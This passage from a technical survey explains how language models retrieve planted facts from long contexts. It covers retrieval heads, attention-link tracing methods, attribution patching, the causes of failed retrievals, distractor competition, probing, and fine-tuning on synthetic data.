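Blocks 18 and 19 are the most interesting part of the map if they come after the needle, because they would then be a relay, like the newlines that hold dictionary entries in Llama. They probably contain filler that follows the needle. Token 500 is in block 15 or 16, depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1, and blocks 18 and 19 begin at least 40 tokens later, which is more than the length of the magic-number sentence. But "near the middle" is approximate, and a needle at depth 0.6 would fall inside these blocks,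 in which case they would contain the needle itself and not a relay.

A relay could also result from Gemma's design. According to the settings published on Hugging Face, the 1B model has a local window of 512 tokens, and every sixth layer is global. In the 22 local layers, a head at the end of a 1,000-token prompt can read back only to about token 488. A needle at token 500 is barely within reach, while blocks 18 and 19 are well inside the window. Moving the needle to depth 0.8 would put all of it within reach of every head. If the relay then disappeared, it would probably have been a way around the window rather than a general part of retrieval.

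The route through the last few blocks is less surprising because they contain the question. Heads there may read the needle while matching its key and then pass something on to the answer position. The map doesn't show whether they pass on the number or only a pointer to it.

### What the subtraction can hide

Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for STREAM. But pruning is an intervention, so success at $k = 6$ shows that the remaining links, together with the three unpruned layers, are enough to produce two correct tokens. It doesn't show which of the remaining links the model needs.

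Subtracting the masks leaves fewer links to consider, but it can remove the most important ones. If a head ranks the needle's block first, the link to that block is in both masks, so subtraction removes it. The graph shows only the links that were missing at $k = 3$, which may be a small part of what retrieval uses.

Many of the remaining links may be irrelevant. Every head has to keep six key blocks for each late query block, even if only one is relevant. Going from $k = 3$ to $k = 6$ therefore adds three links whether or not they help. The two searches also start from different divisions of the text, so the sampling shortcut may make one miss a block that the other finds. The head's own ranking of the blocks doesn't explain that difference.

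Some links may result from successful retrieval rather than cause it, because once the runs diverge, later layers receive different vectors and choose different blocks. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to measuring attention weights under pruning, since discarding blocks changes the weights.

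They also found that pruning can change how much a model relies on a piece of text. On a key-value task, they changed one token in a planted passage so that it named a wrong answer, then measured the effect. Compared with full attention, the effect in Qwen3-8B was 0.31 logits smaller under light pruning and 0.93 logits larger under heavy pruning. A route that STREAM finds in a pruned model may therefore matter less or more in the intact model.

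STREAM also leaves out the MLP blocks and the residual stream. Suppose a head in layer 6 moves the number to block 18 and a head in layer 12 reads it there. Between those layers, the number stays in the residual stream at block 18 without an attention link. A graph of attention links alone therefore has a gap, unless heads in the layers between happen to keep links from block 18 to itself. The block scores use only queries and keys, so they don't measure what a head writes.

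*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a small model trained to look up one bit in a memory. Flipping the bit at the requested address changed the model's output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. But with a large memory, attention hardly concentrated on the right cell for most addresses. Patching the residual stream showed the bit moving towards the output across the layers. A method that keeps only the strongest attention links could miss a route like this.

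### Restoring and cutting the traced links

A follow-up experiment could test the map by taking the failing run at $k = 3$ and restoring only the links on the route through blocks 18 and 19. The normalised effect from activation patching, with the $k = 3$ run as 0 and the $k = 6$ run as 1, can then measure how much of the lost performance comes back. Restoring the same number of links to and from neighbouring blocks, in the same layers, would show whether adding links elsewhere helps as much.

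The reverse experiment cuts the traced links and leaves the rest of the model's attention in place. This is a form of attention knockout, which *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes as blocking edges between positions in a window of layers. The experimenter can set the scores of the traced links to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights still add up to one. The experimenter should do this with full attention as well as at $k = 6$, to check that the route matters outside the pruned model. Cutting each route alone and then both together would show whether either can replace the other.

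Ren and colleagues ran a similar experiment with evidence blocks. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under sparse attention and controlled which blocks were visible, without changing the prompt. In one condition the model could read the block with the right evidence, and in the other it could read a block with wrong evidence. As a control, they replayed the model's own choice of blocks, and this never changed the predicted answer.

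The wrong evidence significantly raised the wrong answer's margin in 13 of 16 combinations of model, task and amount of pruning. The increase reached 2.08 logits when the task was checking scientific claims, but never exceeded 0.13 on key-value retrieval, which is closer to finding a needle. The method clearly detects a route's influence, but a needle test may need many prompts to measure it.

Ren and colleagues also isolated a planted block from all the others, which reduced its influence from 4.48 logits to exactly zero. This result was guaranteed, because a block that no other position can read can't affect the answer, but it is a useful check that the code cuts what it should. Cutting one of several routes is more informative because the outcome isn't certain in advance.

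### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, include the MLP blocks and the residual stream in their graph. They start from the final vector at the answer position and work backwards. Each vector is a sum of inputs from attention heads reading particular positions, from an MLP block, or from the residual stream. The algorithm keeps the inputs whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the vectors they came from, and repeats.

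An input $\mathbf{z}_j$ is important if it is close to the sum $\mathbf{y}$:

$$p_j = \max\bigl(\|\mathbf{y}\|_1 - \|\mathbf{z}_j - \mathbf{y}\|_1,\; 0\bigr), \qquad \text{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Take three inputs that add up to $\mathbf{y} = (4, 2)$, so $\|\mathbf{y}\|_1 = 6$:

| Input | Distance from $\mathbf{y}$ | $p$ | Importance |
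|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 | 5 | 0.625 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.375 |
| (−1, −1) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last input changes the sum but scores zero because it points the opposite way. A head that helps retrieval by erasing a distractor could score zero for the same reason. The measure also doesn't account for which answer an input favours, so an input that makes up much of the vector but raises every number's logit equally ranks above a small one that favours 12345.

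This explains why the routes contain many general-purpose heads. When GPT-2 small predicted a name to complete a sentence, the routes included the heads that patching had already identified, along with several that were active on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita filtered out the general-purpose heads by comparing the routes with those for a contrasting prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024) notes that the method needs no matched prompts but tends to find larger, more generic circuits than path patching, which swaps the signal along chosen connections.

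Ferrando and Voita's method needed one forward pass and about 5 seconds for a batch of 50 single-sentence examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search that uses patching. But in a long prompt, each vector on the route has an input from every earlier position in every head, so the computation grows quickly as the route branches. A fixed threshold can also remove small inputs that add up to a large share of a vector. If 200 tokens each contribute 0.3% of a vector, they make up 60% of it, but a threshold of 1% removes them all.

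### How attribution patching compares

Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping a state between two prompts, can also score the links between components. Unlike the other two methods, it estimates the effect on a chosen output, such as the logit difference between 12345 and 54321.

| Method | What it measures | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Which key blocks best match a query block | One forward pass for each $k$ tried |
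| Information flow routes | How much each input contributes to a vector | One forward pass |
| Attribution patching | The estimated effect of a swap on the answer | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared information flow routes with attribution patching on short prompts. They kept the links that each method ranked highest, replaced the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the model's logit difference remained. The score below is the average distance from full recovery over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

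| Model and task | Attribution patching | Information flow routes | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice from facts in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The multiple-choice task most resembles a needle test, since the prompt includes the statement that a box is brown, followed by a question about the box's colour. Attribution patching did far better on it, and on one task the information flow routes were worse than random links.

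The comparison somewhat favours attribution patching because it used the same kind of contrasting prompts as the evaluation. Attribution patching and the evaluation therefore both leave out parts of the model that behave identically in the two prompts. Mueller and colleagues also tested both methods on a small model trained to contain a known circuit, and the scores were almost equal, with 0.73 for attribution patching and 0.71 for information flow routes, where 1 is perfect. Information flow routes may therefore be better at finding parts that take part in a computation than at finding parts that decide between two answers.

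*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows that attribution patching underestimates the effect of changing a query or key when attention is saturated. This matters particularly for retrieval heads, because the more firmly a head attends to the needle, the less important the needle's key appears. Suppose a head gives the needle 99% of its attention, and swapping the needle's key lowers its match score by 10. The attention weight falls from 0.99 to about 0.004. But at a weight of 0.99 the softmax is almost flat, with a slope of $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.1.

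Their correction recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows, which requires less additional compute than two forward passes. They also found that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, and a small error in the estimate can then hide a real effect. To reduce this risk, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead replaces the ordinary gradient with a rule called RelP, and reports that its version works well for links between large components of Llama 3.1.

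Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses. It works reasonably well for small parts such as a head's output and badly for whole residual vectors. In this kind of search, missing an important part is worse than including an unimportant one, because real patches can remove the false positives later.

At 100,000 tokens, attribution patching has the same memory problem, because storing a gradient for every attention weight takes as much space as the attention pattern itself, another 20 GB per head. Working with blocks would reduce this. STREAM could supply a shortlist of blocks, but the shortlist would be useful only if STREAM's search had kept the needle. The experimenter knows where the needle is, so it would make sense to add its block to every shortlist by hand.

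## Finding where a failed retrieval breaks down

Most of the experiments so far looked at trials in which the model found the needle. When it fails, an experimenter can rarely tell why from the wrong answer alone. A model that answers 54321 instead of 12345 may have read another needle, or it may have read the right one and then favoured the wrong number. The two failures involve different internal activity, so an experimenter can tell them apart by checking each step of the retrieval.

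### Four kinds of failure

| What went wrong | Typical answer | Trace inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed the needle | An invented number, or "the text doesn't say" | Retrieval heads attend to the sink or to filler |
| It read a rival | 54321 | Retrieval heads attend to the rival |
| The number arrived but had no effect | Any wrong answer | Heads write towards "123", but another token has the highest logit |
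| It lost the answer while generating it | "123", then the wrong digits | The first answer token is right and a later one is wrong |

Attention at the answer position distinguishes a missed needle from confusion with a rival passage. The retrieval heads attend to the rival if the model confused it with the needle, and to nothing useful if the model missed the needle.

The experimenter has to measure what the heads write to tell whether they copied a rival number or the correct number arrived but had no effect. If the needle adds as much to the logit of "123" as it does in successful trials, the problem probably occurs after the heads. A stronger test is to patch the heads' outputs from a successful run into the failed one. If this corrects the answer, the heads were writing the wrong content.

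The first answer token shows whether the model lost the answer during generation. If the model outputs "123" and then gets the rest wrong, it found the needle. If the first token is wrong, the experimenter can supply "123" and see whether the model continues with "45".

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use two further measures that need only the logits. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of possible answers, $V$ the right one and $z(x)$ the logit of token $x$:

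$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in \mathcal{C}} z(v) - \max_{x \notin \mathcal{C}} z(x), \qquad \text{ValueGap} = z(V) - \max_{v \in \mathcal{C},\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

Suppose the logits are 14 for the correct value, "123", 16 for a wrong value, "543", and 12 for the best token that isn't a candidate answer. GateGap is 4, so the model is giving a number, and ValueGap is −2, so it ranks the wrong number higher. Karim and colleagues tested small models on looking up a value in a text full of decoys. In all eight combinations of model and task that they list, more than half of the errors were wrong candidates. The two gaps help locate the failure, but they don't show whether the model read a wrong value or failed to use the right one.

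A purely recurrent model can fail even earlier, by not storing the needle. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) traces Mamba's retrieval failures to this step. A transformer with full attention keeps the needle in its cache however long the text is.

### Where retrieval heads look when the answer is wrong

Wu and colleagues found three types of error in their needle tests:

| Error | What the retrieval heads attended to |
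|---|---|
| Incomplete answer | Only part of the needle, for example missing "eat a sandwich" |
| Wrong extraction (irrelevant text from the haystack) | The wrong part of the haystack |
| Invention | Mostly the attention sink |

An invented answer corresponds to the attention heads missing the needle, and a wrongly extracted answer to the heads reading something else instead. An incomplete answer fails during generation, but for the same reason as an invented one. Each answer token needs its own retrieval, and the heads find the needle for some tokens but miss it for others.

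The list has no category for a number that arrives without effect, because attention alone can't reveal that kind of failure.

Attention patterns also don't show why the heads attended to the wrong place. The heads may have received a bad query, as when a distractor in Variengien and Winsor's experiment changed what Pythia-12B searched for.

### Competition for attention

A rival can also draw attention away from the needle directly, because the attention weights have to add up to one. If $s^{*}$ is the needle's match score and $s_j$ the score of each other token, the needle's share is

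$$a^{*} = \frac{e^{s^{*}}}{e^{s^{*}} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

For simplicity, suppose the needle and the rival are one token each. If the needle scores 10 and a thousand unrelated tokens score 0, the needle gets 22,026/23,026, or 96%, of the attention, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026 and $e^{0}$ is 1. If a single rival that also scores 10 replaces the thousand tokens, the needle's share drops to 50%. It would take about 22,000 unrelated tokens to lower the share that far.

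Unrelated text is cheap in this example, but it isn't free. With 100,000 such tokens, the needle's share would be 18%.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured these scores in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The passage with the answer outscored repeated filler by about 7 to 10, but outscored passages on the same topic by only 2 to 3. On average, one token from a same-topic passage took as much attention as about 340 tokens of filler ($e^{5.83} \approx 340$). If a tenth of the distracting text is on the same topic and the rest is filler, that tenth takes 97% of the attention that goes to distracting text.

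The formula therefore predicts that the first few distractors cause most of the loss of accuracy, and Gao and colleagues found this pattern in most of their tests. In one test with 128,000-token contexts, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss of accuracy occurred when the first 10% of the filler became topical.

More distractors also raise the chance that one of them matches the question well. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) models distractor scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $N$ scores is then roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, and the needle's margin has to grow at the same rate. Going from 100 to 10,000 distractors raises the highest score from about $3.0\sigma$ to $4.3\sigma$. The real scores were not normally distributed, but in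 Llama-3-8B, with 20 to 100 distractors, the highest score averaged 93–97% of the predicted value.

### Liu's test of length against competition

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether retrieval fails because of length or because of competition. Liu ran 126,473 trials on five models from the Qwen, SmolLM, OLMo and Llama families, each with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The needle was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." For every trial, Liu kept the needle, its position and the total length the same and changed only the surrounding text.

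Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler used the needle's wording, with keys drawn at random from 51 nouns, so some statements gave a different code for the river. In a third condition, Liu masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it. The loss is the drop in the log-probability of the right code compared with a prompt without filler. A loss of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

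The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The losses are medians at 32,000 tokens, with random numbers as the neutral filler.

| Text around the needle | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.96 to 1.00 (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.004 |
| Neutral, masked | 0.48 to 0.54 (32,000 tokens) | 1.20 |
| Competing statements | 0.11 to 0.21 (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 4.76 |

Three of the other models also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler, although Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was the exception, with an accuracy of 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

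Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from rivals, meaning statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 0.97 without a rival and between 0.25 and 0.52 with one or more. Statements about other keys had little effect at these lengths. Their effect in longer contexts is unknown because every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

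### Rivals that nobody could rule out

A flaw in the design affects how to read these numbers. If one sentence gives 4821 as the river's code and another gives 7390, nothing in the prompt shows which is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

A guesser does best by giving each of the $n + 1$ codes the same probability, which gives an average loss of $\ln(n + 1)$. The table compares this loss with Liu's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

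| Rivals | Loss from guessing evenly | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

About half of the loss is therefore unavoidable. The rest probably arises because the model puts too much probability on one code instead of spreading it over several.

Ghaffari and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3-8B, with decoys that differed from the needle only in the number. Accuracy was 1.00 with no decoys, 0.67 with one and 0.33 with two. Guessing would give 1.00, 0.50 and 0.33. With 15 trials per point, the results are hard to tell apart from guessing.

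Competition is much weaker when the question has a definite answer. In another of their tests, 300 records shared a format but were about different people or things. Claude Sonnet 4 still answered 88.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 96.7%, while both answered 100% correctly when the other records were unrelated.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, found that closely competing passages had a moderate effect on how well models answered ordinary questions. They gave two small models 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. Replacing 15 of the 19 closest competitors with less relevant passages raised Phi-2's share of exact answers from 24.5% to 30.5%. When given only the passage with the answer, Phi-2 scored 52.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved by 4.5 points with 50-word passages and not at all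 with 80-word passages.

### Attention as a predictor of failure

Liu also measured how much attention the needle kept. For each model, Liu selected the eight heads that attended most to the needle in the prompt without filler, then averaged their attention to it from the last position to get $a^{*}$. Across the five models, $\log(1/a^{*})$ explained 35–58% of the variance in loss at lengths of 512 to 2,048 tokens, compared with 2–8% for the logarithm of the length.

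In contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention still explained much more of the variance than length did (32% versus 2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 33% versus 3% in Llama-3.2-3B). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until $a^{*}$ fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply.

Liu measured attention and loss in the same run and never changed the attention to see whether the loss changed too, so these results show only that attention predicts loss, not that it causes it. Ambiguous questions also make attention look like a better explanation. When two sentences are equally good answers, attention shows which one the model picked, and that choice determines the loss. In contexts without a competing answer, attention explained only 2–10% of the variance, though there was also little loss to explain.

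A causal test could cut the attention links from the answer position to the rival in the eight heads, changing nothing else. If this restored the right answer, the rival's share of attention in those heads would be part of the cause of the failure. Gao and colleagues tried a less targeted change, sharpening the softmax so that the highest-scoring tokens received more attention, and accuracy fell. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it, so the result provides little evidence about competition in particular.

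### Does length hurt without competition?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that a longer context makes models worse at solving problems even when they retrieve the facts perfectly. They took short problems, placed up to 30,000 tokens of other text between the facts and the question, and asked models to recite the problem or to solve it. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

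The model was tested on reciting the facts and solving the problem in separate runs, so the result shows only that it could retrieve the facts when asked to repeat them. It may not have retrieved them while solving the problem.

Du and colleagues masked the filler to remove distraction altogether. The model could then attend only to the facts and the question, but accuracy still fell. The table shows the loss in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

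| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 50.0 | 34.0 |
| School maths problems | 19.6 | 15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 21.1 | 11.8 |
| Writing code | 50.0 | 7.9 |

Liu objects that masking isn't a fair test of length. Masked tokens still count towards position numbers, so the facts might end at position 100 and the question begin at position 30,100 with nothing visible between them. Such gaps never occur in training. In Liu's needle task, masking the neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. The gap itself must therefore cause some of the drop, at least in that model. Masking did much less damage in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

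The objection is convincing for retrieval but only partly settles the matter for reasoning. Liu reproduced the losses on MMLU with masked filler, then compared several kinds of filler in Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Whitespace did by far the most damage, which weakens another of Du and colleagues' controls. They had filled the gap with spaces because they assumed spaces would distract the model least. They also tried putting the spaces before the facts, which kept the facts right next to the question, and accuracy still fell by up to 20%. The whitespace itself might explain that loss, since there was no gap between the facts and the question.

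Length alone could therefore still impair reasoning. Neutral text lowered the score by 1.6 points at 4,096 tokens, and Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU at greater lengths. Du and colleagues also found losses with essays, although essays may distract a model as well as lengthen the prompt.

Gao and colleagues provide evidence that length matters once a text contains strong distractors. They started with contexts of 131,000 tokens and removed random passages while keeping about 26,000 tokens of topical distractors. Until the context was down to 47,000 tokens, removing random passages helped about as much as removing topical passages from a context that consisted mostly of them. If the topical passages caused nearly all the difficulty, removing the random ones should have helped little. Either length itself hurts retrieval, or ordinary passages interfere with it more than repeated filler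 does.

Shortening the text helps when the model can pick out the right part. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B recite a maths problem from a long prompt and then solve it from the recitation alone. At 26,250 tokens, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### "Know but don't tell"

Models can recite a problem and then fail to solve it, which suggests that information can be present without being used. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) looked for this inside the model with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a hidden state. The prompts contained either 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 documents. For each layer, a linear probe used the hidden state at the last position to predict where in the list the relevant item was.

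With the identifiers, the best probe was almost always right, even when the model gave the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell". They also found that the model answered correctly less often when the probe did best at a later layer. Items in the middle of the text needed more layers.

However, the probe only had to choose one of 100 positions, while the model had to reproduce a long identifier without a mistake. A model could locate the right pair but still generate the identifier incorrectly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating an item is different from being able to quote it. In terms of the three mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, the hidden state may encode the item's position in the list before any attention head has retrieved its value.

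A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose the vector at the last position has two parts, one that encodes the needle's position and one that later layers use. A probe can learn to read the first part perfectly, even though changing that part would never affect the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

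In the counting study by Shan and colleagues, the count a probe could read at the last record failed this test. But removing the count-related part of the vector at the answer position gave evidence that this part had a causal role.

Two later papers show how probes can mislead in other settings. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that reason in writing, just before they mentioned a candidate that wasn't their final answer. Probes predicted the upcoming mention much better than the final answer, so a probe that seems to detect a decision may be detecting the next word. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a baseline using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes of the hidden states. A needle study should include baselines such as a probe trained on shuffled labels and a classifier given only the output.

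### Later tests of unused information

Karim and colleagues came closer to testing whether the answer itself arrives. Their prompts assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler after each, and then ask for the first key's value. They trained probes on the trials in which Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong candidate. A probe on the final layer recovered the right word in 74% of these trials with 256 tokens of filler and in 39% with 512 tokens. Chance was about 2%.

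This probe predicts the value, which makes it more relevant than a probe for position. But the final layer's vector also determines the logits of all the candidates. If the right answer is "apple" and its logit is a close second to that of "banana", a probe can learn to pick out the runner-up. The right word would then have reached the last position and affected the logits, but not enough to become the output.

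Patching suggests that attention was partly responsible for the failed retrievals. Karim and colleagues copied states from successful runs into failed ones in three model families. Late attention layers helped restore the right answer, while late MLP blocks worked against it. Replacing the attention layers' output should have made little difference if they had already delivered everything needed in the failed runs.

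Repeating the right assignments every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at 1,024 tokens. This shows that the model could do the task, but not which step had failed, because extra copies also give the right value more attention.

Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, looked for facts that a model attends to but never mentions. In one prompt, Nancy is 92 and Quinn is 77 years younger, with the two facts in separate places. When asked for Quinn's age, a model might find the age difference but then write that Nancy's age is unknown. In such cases, the model often attended to the omitted fact early in its written reasoning.

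They then filtered out likely attention sinks, selected the ten sentences that received the most attention during the reasoning, and gave these back to the model. At 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 14% to 57%. But accuracy still reached 48% when they selected sentences using attention from random tokens instead of the model's own reasoning. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on what the model attended to while reasoning. It may come largely from repeating likely facts in a short list, where the model can find them more easily.

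## Checking whether the findings hold outside the needle task

A needle test picks out the attention heads that find and copy a planted sentence. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same heads to answer questions about a report or to solve a maths problem. There are three ways to check:

| Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| Score the heads on another task | They attend to the relevant text there too |
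| Remove them | The model relies on them there |
| Strengthen them | They were limiting the model's performance there |

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. A head can attend to the right passage in a second task without being necessary, because other heads deliver the same content. A model can also depend on a head that scores low, as Llama-3.1-8B does on its gather head. Removing heads may hurt performance on the second task only because it damages an ability every task requires, such as fluent writing. Strengthening the heads won't help if the model fails for another reason, for instance if it finds both facts but can't combine them.

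The tests are fair only if the experimenter chooses the heads on the needle task and then keeps the list fixed. It also helps to know how large a drop in score to expect. Suppose removing the needle heads lowers a model's score on questions about news articles by 5 points. If removing the same number of heads chosen on news questions lowers it by 40 points, the heads chosen on the needle task are only a small part of what the model uses to answer those questions.

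### Question answering and written reasoning

Wu and colleagues ran the removal test on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from single paragraphs of recent news articles, so Mistral couldn't have learned the answers in training. Masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Retrieval heads therefore matter for ordinary documents too, but these losses are much smaller than on the needle test, where performance collapsed.

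Wu and colleagues also used MMLU, MuSiQue's multi-step questions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model gave only an answer, but lowered its scores considerably when it wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that short answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the MLP blocks, whereas written reasoning requires the model to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. In the errors they inspected, the model had missed important information in the question.

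This explanation fits MMLU better than GSM8K. The numbers in a maths problem are in the prompt, so the model has to read them whether or not it writes out its steps. A model of this size probably solves few such problems without written steps, so its accuracy there could not fall much. Long answers are also more fragile, because a serious error at any token can make the rest wrong.

The MMLU result does not rule out that the benchmark requires retrieval. Bick and colleagues found that Llama uses its gather and aggregate heads to match an answer to its letter, and the retrieval score would not detect either type of head.

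### Models trained on synthetic data

If artificial needles and real documents call on the same mechanism, training on one should develop the heads that the other requires. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to handle 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000. They trained only the attention heads, using real or synthetic data for three tasks:

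- **MDQA:** answer a question from one paragraph among many.
- **MuSiQue:** answer a question by combining three facts from different paragraphs.
- **SummHay:** name the two documents out of ten that support a statement.

The synthetic data varied in realism. The needles could mention either real people and places or four-character codes, and the haystack could be varied text or repeated filler. The symbolic versions contained no natural language. In the MuSiQue version, the model had to follow a chain of keys through dictionaries of random codes. The table shows Llama's F1 scores on the real tasks.

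| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Zhao and colleagues then computed retrieval scores for each model on the kind of data it had trained on. They counted any head with a score above zero as a retrieval head, a much looser rule than the usual threshold of 0.1. These are the results for Llama on MuSiQue:

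| Training data | Retrieval heads | Share of the real-data heads included | F1 on the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 129 | 100% | 0.45 |
| Real names, repeated filler | 112 | 66% | 0.41 |
| Symbolic | 100 | 67% | 0.32 |
| Codes, repeated filler | 74 | 47% | 0.34 |
| Codes, varied text | 67 | 45% | 0.29 |

The retrieval heads that formed in training on synthetic data were mostly a subset of those that formed in training on real data. The best synthetic data produced 112 retrieval heads, and 76% of them were also retrieval heads in the model trained on real data.

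Models that shared more of the real-data heads tended to perform better. For Llama, the rank correlation between this share and F1 was 1.00 on SummHay, 0.75 on MuSiQue and 0.22 on MDQA. For Mistral, it was 0.82, 0.40 and 0.16. But these correlations include the model trained on real data, which has all of these heads by definition and scores highest. Without it, Llama's correlation stays at 1.00 on SummHay, where only five models remain, but falls to about 0.6 on MuSiQue and disappears on MDQA.

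Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning the right retrieval heads is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. The MuSiQue results support "not sufficient", since Llama trained on symbolic data developed as many of the real-data heads as it did with the best synthetic data, but scored much lower. The heads are necessary in the sense that the models rely on them, since masking the top-scoring heads hurt performance more than masking random ones. But a model can do fairly well without developing the full set. On MDQA, Llama trained only on real "who" questions had the smallest share of the real-data heads, 63%, yet its F1 of 0.65 was higher than that of any model trained on synthetic data.

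One experiment examined what synthetic training failed to teach by running the same prompt through two models, one trained on real data and one on symbolic synthetic data, and copying attention head outputs from the first into the second. Copying the outputs of 71 heads that both models used for retrieval raised the symbolic model's F1 on MDQA from 0.48 to 0.73. Copying those of 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50, and copying those of 71 heads that only the real-data model used for retrieval lowered it to 0.43. The symbolic model had apparently learned to retrieve with many of the right heads, but not to use them well on real text. One possible reason is that its earlier layers supply those heads with different information.

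This pattern didn't hold everywhere. In Llama, the shared heads were the best choice in about two thirds of the 17 comparisons, and in one MuSiQue comparison copying them reduced F1 from 0.29 to 0.19. When Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the MLP blocks, the heads found only in the real-data model were the best choice slightly more often than the shared ones.

The three real tasks also differed in which heads scored high. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' head scores by cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical pattern. In Llama, the similarity was 0.84 between MDQA and MuSiQue but only 0.44 between MDQA and SummHay. Scores for attending to the supporting passage in SummHay had a similarity of just 0.15 to the MDQA scores and 0.08 to the SummHay scores for copying the document's number. So copying an answer seems to involve similar heads in different question-answering tasks,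 while finding a passage by its meaning seems to involve others.

### Training a model to strengthen its retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tried to strengthen retrieval heads instead of removing them. Their method, RetMask, has three steps:

1. Use needle tests of up to 5,000 tokens to find the retrieval heads, which gave 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 79 in Qwen3-8B.
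2. Give ordinary chat instructions to the model and to a copy with those heads disabled.
3. Train the model to prefer the intact model's responses.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an instruction $x$, let $y_w$ be the intact model's response and $y_l$ the response with the heads disabled. The training minimises

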